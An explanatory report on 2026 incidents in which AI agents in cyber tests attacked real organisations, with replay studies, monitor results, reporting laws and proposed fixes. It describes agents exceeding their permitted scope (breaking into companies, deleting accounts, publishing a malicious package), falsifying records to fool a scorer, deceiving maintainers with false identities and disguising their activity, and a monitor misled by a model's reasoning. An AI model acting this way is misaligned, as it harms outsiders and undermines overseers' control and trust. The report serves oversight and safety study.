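OpenAI's agents had to break out of their test environment before they could attack Hugging Face. In most of the other known cases, models could reach outside systems without breaking out. During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems from tests that were supposed to be offline. In late July, agents in a British government test that deliberately gave them internet access also targeted real people.

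### One mistake at a shared testing firm

Irregular, a security firm, runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The exercises were meant to have no internet access, and the models were told they had none, but the machines were connected to the internet.

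Anthropic found in July that its own tests had let models act on real systems, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. The company contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

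That count was too low, because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The January incident means the connection had been open for about six months before anyone noticed.

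Irregular told the other developers within days. It regards the breaches at all four developers as a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI heard on 29 July that one of its models had broken into a real website because the site's domain matched the name of the fictional target. The model had also found credentials and used them to operate the site (OpenAI, 2026).

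Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake with a company whose name was nearly identical to its target's. It found accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Neither developer has named the company its model broke into, so the two might be the same. If so, models from two developers broke into one company because a testing firm had given the target a name too close to that company's.

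Meta confirmed its case on 5 August but gave few details. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta said the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal systems.

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, according to a September report (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The Irish Times reported that Google had known since the end of July but decided it did not need to tell the public (*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials left in a public repository. It reportedly took no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies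 in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Because of the error, models got into about nine organisations, or fewer if some were counted more than once. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and acknowledged that either company could have checked for internet access beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's version seems fairer, because any of the four developers could have asked for a basic test of whether a supposedly offline machine could reach the internet. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment.

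The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That explains well how the models got online, but not why some stopped when they recognised where they were and others carried on.

### Which models stopped

| Model | Response to signs that the target was real | What it did next |
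|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated to the exercise | Carried on until it ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but usually assumed it was part of the exercise | Carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed the signs and explained them away | Carried on until the session timed out |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Decided the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company | Stopped |
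| Gemini | Concluded that it had reached real companies, by Google's account | Stopped in all three cases |
| OpenAI's model | Mistook the site for part of the exercise, by OpenAI's account | Not public |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic has published by far the most about its models' behaviour. The models all had their usual safety training, but the classifiers that protect the public products were off. To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic reran each of the three incidents it had first reported. It started each rerun from a saved point, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw, and counted how often the model still went ahead.

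Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most damaging of those three. In the worst run, the model downloaded the email addresses of a company's users, read private data and deleted an account, although it had recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the decision, the model acted against the company's site 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when it also saw a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had wrongly assumed that it had permission, and its original instructions did not limit where it could look for the flag.

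Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. It found a document in the exercise that instructed the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model then spent most of the run trying to open an account on PyPI, the public library of Python software, so that it could publish a malicious package under that name. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

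Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The model's original reasoning had clearly acknowledged this for about 1%.

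Clearer evidence that the network was real changed what the model said more than what it did. When Anthropic added signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the model conceded that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. It gave up that way of uploading the package only when Anthropic stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

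These results contradicted part of Anthropic's first explanation. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude believed its targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. The replays are better evidence because they don't depend on what Claude says about itself. But they start partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

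A clear limit in the instructions might have prevented both attacks, but its effect might have faded during the original run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured by its internal research model, the newest of the three, because it recognised a real company and stopped without help. By then it had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one company's systems. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions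 were strongly linked, it might never have stopped. The model probably stopped by luck the first time, and that stop had been the main evidence for Anthropic's tentative suggestion that newer models respond better.

The same model readily gave up when it had a proper way to do so. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, making its task impossible. When Anthropic replayed this point with instructions that allowed the model to end a broken exercise without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a similar problem in January, when it accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also got into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Compared with the Mythos 5 case, less of the blame belongs to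 the model and more to the people who set up the test.

Gemini has the best record in the table because it stopped in all three cases. But it stopped only after getting into each company's systems, and Google has not published transcripts or replays. Anthropic's research model would have looked just as good if Anthropic had reported only that the model stopped.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so their scores are a poor guide to how they would act on the real internet.

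Part of the difference may come from a training choice. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it much more usable and the company worried that the exercises made models lazy. It now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

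### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to measure what models could do with the resources of a human attacker, so it let them use the internet, mainly to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs, but they had only about nine runs each, and some of them may have been less capable.

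The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The model also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up didn't work, and AISI found no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

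The most serious actions came from a Mythos 5 agent that apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project, invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then backed up the denial under a second false identity. It planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that the second would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

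The human maintainer refused the code. Someone who suspected it was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

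The design of the test was partly to blame. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's technical report, AISI named five possible contributing factors. One was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. OpenAI pointed out that the instructions did name the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents misbehaved in some runs even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

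Willison thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. That is a fair criticism of AISI, which admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. But it explains the agents' conduct less well, because giving an agent internet access to download tools doesn't make it likely to invent a person to deceive a volunteer programmer.

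Anthropic wrote in September that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four Irregular incidents. That assessment did not cover the tests by Britain's AISI, in which the same model, Mythos 5, tried to disguise what it had done. It was deceiving the project's maintainers rather than its testers, but only the maintainers were in a position to stop it.

### An invited escape, earlier warnings and visa forms

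Anthropic had seen a model get out of a restricted environment before any of these cases became public. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a test in which an early version of the model ran in a sandbox that could reach only a few approved services. Its instructions were to try to escape and to message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email.

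The test was meant to measure the model's ability to escape, so the escape is not evidence that the model was disobedient. However, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Three months before the attack on Hugging Face, the test showed that a model could get around a restriction on its internet access and might keep acting after completing its assignment.

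OpenAI had reported a milder case involving its o1 model in September 2024. The target in a hacking exercise had failed to start. The model explored the test network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the flag. It never left the machines set aside for testing. Two of the Irregular incidents, almost two years later, involved much the same combination of a broken exercise and unsecured access.

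Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in a paper on their ROME agent that the company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic during training. They traced it to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which was part of its task.

In the most recent case, which did not involve a break-in, Anthropic's agents acted on websites that the company did not name in the account it published on 9 October 2026. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

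It is unclear from these details whether the agents were supposed to have internet access, so the case is hard to compare with the others. The agents seem to have done almost no practical damage. But filling in a public form takes no hacking skill, and a classifier that looks for cyberattacks would be unlikely to block it. OpenAI's agents caused trouble on the public wikis through similarly ordinary actions.

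### Broken, left open or opened on purpose

Much of the public discussion has treated these incidents as escapes. Fortune headlined its article on the Irregular cases *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan (2026)). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that the models had not escaped. In a letter asking Meta for a detailed account, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester described "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access" (Blunt Rochester (2026)). OpenAI's agents did make such an effort in July, but the models in Irregular's tests found a connection that was already there.

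Each kind of failure is evidence of something different. OpenAI described its environment as "highly isolated", and it was sealed except for an internal service through which models could install software. The agents used previously unknown flaws, which a check that the environment was set up as intended would have missed. The case shows that OpenAI had overestimated its barrier and that the agents were able and willing to defeat it.

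In Irregular's tests, someone had left the environment open to the internet by mistake. This reflects worse on the developers' diligence, because a routine check would have caught it. The tests are weaker evidence of what the models could do, since the models got into the companies' systems with basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. The models' intentions are also harder to judge because they had been told, falsely, that they were offline, which gave them some reason to think that a website in front of them was fake.

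AISI opened its environment deliberately but misjudged what the agents would do with the access. Nobody had misled the agents about the connection, so the results are somewhat clearer evidence of how they treat strangers. AISI still can't say to what extent the agents understood that those strangers were real.

How a model got online is a poor measure of how badly it behaved, since the most elaborate deception of people in any of these cases came from an agent that didn't have to break out of anything. But a model that used open internet access might not have respected a block if there had been one. Anthropic tested this with simulated programming and data tasks that no model could finish without probing or crossing the edge of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

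## How much of the record is missing?

By the end of June 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had got into or misused other people's systems in at least six cases, none of which the public knew about. Two involved Claude, in January and April, and one involved Gemini, in May. In the other three, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, filled public wikis with messages and got into Australia's Medicare portal. Anyone judging the developers by the public record at that point would have thought that models almost never reached real systems by accident. All six cases came out between July and October. The two Claude cases came out because OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own logs.

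### How long incidents stayed hidden

The table covers ten incidents for which at least three of the four facts are public. Several of the 2026 dates come from Willison's running record.

| Incident | Began | Detected | Public learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer copied chip files | May 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Google |
| Hacker read OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | Not public |
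| Russian group read Microsoft's email | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | Microsoft |
| Chinese group used Claude for espionage | Not public | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 21 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic |
| Claude got into real systems from tests | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
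| OpenAI's agents edited public wikis | 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 4 September 2026 | A volunteer at one wiki |
| Gemini got into three companies | May 2026 | End of July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Probably Irregular, the testing firm |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | About 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Agents targeted strangers in a UK test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 5 August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test |

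The developer found the problem first in four of the ten cases. Only one of those four was among the six cases from 2026, and Anthropic found it by searching its logs. The older cases mostly involved a company's own files, email and customer accounts, which its security staff already watched. Most of the newer ones involved what a model did on somebody else's computers, which developers seem to have watched much less closely. Ten hand-picked cases can't support a precise percentage. The RubyGems attack, for example, is missing from the table because it is unclear when anyone first noticed it.

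Eight of the cases have known start and detection dates. In four of these, the problem went undetected for at least six weeks, and the Google engineer's copying went on for 19 months.

Hugging Face noticed fastest. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. It ended two days after the company detected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face therefore detected the attack about two days after it started, around the time the agents got into the company's own servers. The attack was very noisy, with some 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but a thief after a set of weights would try to be much quieter.

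Hugging Face also had trouble investigating, because safeguards meant to stop attackers slowed it down. It first tried to analyse the attack logs with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Problems became public anywhere from less than a day to about 15 months after somebody noticed them. In both the OpenAI forum and Google Gemini cases, the company knew and decided that it didn't need to tell the public, but a newspaper then reported what had happened. Google's reason, as quoted by Willison, was that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each intrusion when it realised that the target was a real company. That is a fair reason not to raise an alarm, but a poor one for saying nothing, because three other developers also used the faulty test set-up.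 Their customers and regulators had an interest in knowing how many models had escaped from it.

### Which failures are most likely to be missing

In most of the cases above, something visible revealed the problem, such as vandalised wiki pages or a tip from an outsider. Theft of weights may leave no such sign if the thief keeps the copy private. The record is emptiest on thefts of leading models, but a lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none occurred there than it is for other kinds of incident.

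The second problem is that companies choose what to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets outsiders tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". In late July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. It warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had none. Within eight weeks, Meta and Google had both confirmed cases. The silence of Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers should therefore be treated as weak evidence that they have had no failures.

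Developers' disclosures can also be incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had broken into four accounts at four publicly available services, but did not name the services, according to Forlini. Anthropic's first count of its own incidents was one too low.

Companies that search thoroughly for failures and publish what they find look worse than companies that don't. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published replays of its models' decisions, so its failures fill more of this record than Google's do. A fairer comparison would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs searched. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Google apparently gave no total for Gemini, so outsiders can't tell whether three break-ins is a high rate or a low one.

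For the same reason, the sudden increase in known cases in 2026 is hard to interpret as a trend. Models had become better at hacking and developers were running far more agents, both of which would produce more incidents. But people had also started looking for incidents. Some of the increase is probably real, and the public record can't show how much.

### How much an empty record can prove

No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's complete weights. This is more reassuring if there were many opportunities for a theft to happen and become known. A convenient unit for measuring those opportunities is the lab-year, or one developer observed for one year.

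Suppose that each developer suffers thefts at an average rate of r per year, and that thefts happen independently. The chance of seeing none in n lab-years is then e^(−rn). The usual 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which an empty record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Observing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from 2022 to 2026 gives about 20 lab-years, so the bound is 3/20, or 15% per developer per year. At that rate, the four together would lose a model about every 20 months.

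This bound assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a share d of thefts is both detected and disclosed, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If half of all thefts become public, it doubles to 30%, or about one theft every ten months across the four companies.

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound with 20 lab-years | Upper bound with 60 lab-years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 5% |
| Half | 30% | 10% |
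| A fifth | 75% | 25% |
| A tenth | 150% | 50% |

A figure above 100% means more than one theft per developer per year, so the empty record rules out almost nothing there. The last column uses a wider group, the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues count as having published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Over five years that would make 60 lab-years, but this is too many because several of the companies had no leading model to steal for much of that time.

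These are upper bounds, not estimates. The true rate could be close to zero, and an empty record is exactly what good security would produce. Still, the calculation relies on several assumptions, and most of them favour the developers:

- **Half of all thefts become public.** This would require, for example, that companies detect 70% of thefts and disclose 70% of those. For state-backed thieves that seems optimistic, since RAND found that the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years. A theft from 2025 might not have come to light yet.
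- **The rate stays constant.** A model from 2022 was a much less attractive target than one that can break into company networks. Counting only 2025 and 2026 leaves eight lab-years for the four companies. The bound is then about 38%, or 75% if half of thefts become public.
- **Thefts are independent.** Developers share suppliers, and one mistake at Irregular affected four of them at once. If a thief could also reach several developers through one supplier, 20 lab-years would contain fewer than 20 separate tests of security.
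- **Every lab-year had something to steal.** Meta published the weights of its main models for much of this period, so those years say little about how well it could guard a secret.
- **LLaMA does not count.** If the 2023 leak of Meta's model is included, the record contains one event instead of none. The bound for one event is about 4.7/n, which gives 24% for 20 lab-years.

The share that becomes public also depends heavily on what the thief wants. If someone steals weights and posts them online, the world finds out within days, as it did with LLaMA. For that kind of theft, d is close to 1 and the 15% bound is reasonable. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret, so d might be a tenth or less. The record is therefore moderately good evidence that leading models don't often get posted online against their developers' wishes, but very weak evidence about espionage.

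### What developers must report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, obliges developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
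2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

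Under the first item, if a foreign state copied a developer's best model, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. The developer can't see what a thief does with the copy, so it might never learn that it had a duty to report.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it uses the same computing threshold and definition of catastrophic risk but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that theft of weights again counts only if it results in death or injury. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states.

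The European Union's Code of Practice is the exception. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right, with a five-day deadline for reporting it. The Code is voluntary, but it explains how a company can meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents. Initial reports should also include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, which is the kind of evidence the American laws leave out.

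| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| Must a company report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody? | No | No | Yes |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on type |
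| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, same condition | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

None of the 2026 cases is publicly known to have led to a report under these rules. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German wiki. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but that is different from filing a report under the law. It is unclear whether any developer reported a case in Europe, although one of the wikis was German and the Code's category of serious breaches includes cyberattacks.

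KQED attributed the gap in California to an exemption for safety evaluations, but that exemption applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation was designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and some of them falsified records of what they had done, so the attack was arguably reportable. However, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the law also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. A simpler explanation for the gap is that nobody was killed or hurt and the damage fell far short of $1 billion.

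SB 53's reporting threshold is too high to provide early warning, because it excluded the most serious known attack by an AI developer's own agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to force AI companies to report every security incident. An agency that received a report of every stolen password would indeed struggle to find the important ones.

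Even a reported incident may stay hidden from the public, because California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state will produce an annual summary with anonymised and combined figures, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. If only two or three developers have reported anything, the public may learn very little from it. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they would need to know about an incident first. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but does not forbid them to keep quiet.

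Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". That month, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed the work California still had to do, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

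Newsom's office released recommendations on 18 November that include broader incident reporting, but they are not yet law. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents where AI models escaped testing environments". The public record supports that number only if each affected organisation or each unauthorised action counts as a separate incident, and in many of those cases the models had not escaped from anything. A legal definition of an incident would have to specify how to count them.

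### What incident databases capture

Until governments publish something, the public depends on volunteers and journalists. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. It is useful for finding cases but unreliable for measuring how long they stayed hidden, because some entries are listed under the date of disclosure, which makes it look as if there was no delay. Its *Anthropic* page lists three break-ins from the Irregular tests under 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed them, although the earliest began in April. The Chinese espionage campaign appears under 13 November 2025, two months after Anthropic detected it.

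Counting a company's entries is no better. One testing firm's mistake accounts for three of Anthropic's entries, and the company's page also includes a lawsuit over song lyrics and a customer's $3,500 billing dispute with a support chatbot. The number of reports on an entry mostly reflects press attention. Each of the three test incidents has 16 reports, and Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's internal systems has one.

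Willison's list is narrower and, for accidental attacks by models, easier to use. But one programmer maintains it on a personal blog, and he created the category only in August 2026, when he found he needed it to keep track.

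## Which fixes have been shown to work?

Few of the fixes that AI developers have adopted come with results from attacks both before and after the change. Jailbreak classifiers are an exception. Paid testers found serious flaws in the latest version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers about a quarter as often per attempt as in the first version. For most measures that protect weights or contain agents, outsiders have only the company's description, though a few measures were tested unintentionally in 2026 when a model encountered them.

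| Evidence | Measures |
|---|---|
| Attackers tried before and after | Classifiers against jailbreaks |
| Developers tested it on recordings or in simulations | Monitors that stop a run, clear limits in an agent's instructions, training on impossible tasks |
| It limited a real incident | Restricted permissions, separation between a cloud company's customers, automatic scanning of uploaded software |
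| Adopted or proposed, with no public test | Limits on outgoing data, fewer accounts with access to weights, approval by two people, weights encrypted in use, routine sandbox checks |
| Tried and failed | Access forms, takedown notices, OpenAI's repair of early July |

### Monitors that stop a run

A real-time monitor checks each action an agent proposes before the computer carries it out. After the July incidents, Anthropic built one for its own tests. It checks whether a model is probing hard at its sandbox, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company could not use the classifiers from its public products because they block hacking, which makes up most of a hacking test.

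In September, Anthropic ran this monitor and three older ones over the records of the first three incidents it had disclosed.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, which checks actions in Claude Code | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
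| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged the run, probably only because the model had described the harm |
| New real-time monitor | Caught it | Caught it | Caught it |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor, itself a Claude model, missed the worst incident because it treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. But a monitor that saw only actions and results would not have worked on the research model, whose actions alone did not look harmful enough to flag. Developers probably need both monitors that see the reasoning and monitors that don't.

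Anthropic reports that the new monitor catches the behaviour "reliably", but this is weak evidence because the company gives no figures and built the monitor in response to these same incidents. The older monitors had a fairer test because nobody had designed them with these cases in mind. Auto mode's result is also uncertain because Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action after a block, and Anthropic did not test enough to know how often the model would eventually have got through.

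Monitoring is even harder during training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning to behave. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid creating that incentive, but it is too early to know whether this works.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions. It says the system it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. Such an alert would have been useful, but it could still have come after the agents were online, because they had been reaching the internet for about three days before they got into Hugging Face.

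An alert also achieves nothing if staff let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 19 July, this rule would have stopped the agents about an hour and 40 minutes before they read OpenAI's stored secrets. The new rule is the most convincing item in OpenAI's plan because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

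### Instructions and training

The easiest fix with any evidence behind it is to tell an agent clearly what it may not do. In Anthropic's replays, an instruction from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking the real company, although reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few turns. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). That description was false in the tests at Irregular.

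Training seems to help too. Anthropic continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting limits, then compared the result with the released Mythos 5. A grading model scored how far each version distorted the evidence to suit its task, from 1 (best) to 10. The median was 6 for the half-trained copy, 4 for the released model and 2 for the version with the extra exercises. Both later versions started from the same half-trained copy, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of two different products, though the test used only 12 simulated scenarios.

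Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that models could cheat on, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models attacked. Removing such tasks from training therefore looks worthwhile. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. The cleanup was incomplete, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

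### Controls that held in 2026

Security teams try to give each account only the permissions it needs, so that a stolen credential gives little access. This limited the damage from OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, but only where Hugging Face had applied it strictly. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, got a server to run its code and took the server's temporary credentials. It could read information about that machine, but was denied access when it tried to read secrets from the wider group of machines. Other agents found a server account that could read a more powerful credential, and used that credential to see across a whole group.

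Cloud companies run many customers' programs on shared machines and keep the programs separate. Modal and OpenAI both say this separation held at Modal, although agents took full control of one customer's program. The agents may not have tried very hard to get past it, since they already had the base with internet access that they were seeking.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which limited its spread. But a security scanner leaked its own credentials to the model, so scanners that run unknown code need their own sandboxes.

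All these controls belonged to other organisations. OpenAI's own controls briefly slowed its agents. On 9 July, its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the shared service that supplied software packages.

### Checking that a sandbox is sealed

The simplest check takes a few minutes. Before a test, a program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and if it succeeds, the test does not start. This check would almost certainly have caught the open connection at Irregular, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

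Finding that kind of weakness requires an attack, so Anthropic's rules for outside testers include having the model itself try to escape before the real test begins. People should watch closely, the model should stop and report if it succeeds, and ideally this should all happen inside a second sandbox. Testers must also confirm that the task is solvable, state which systems the model may touch, and run a monitor that can end the test. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules, and says it follows them too.

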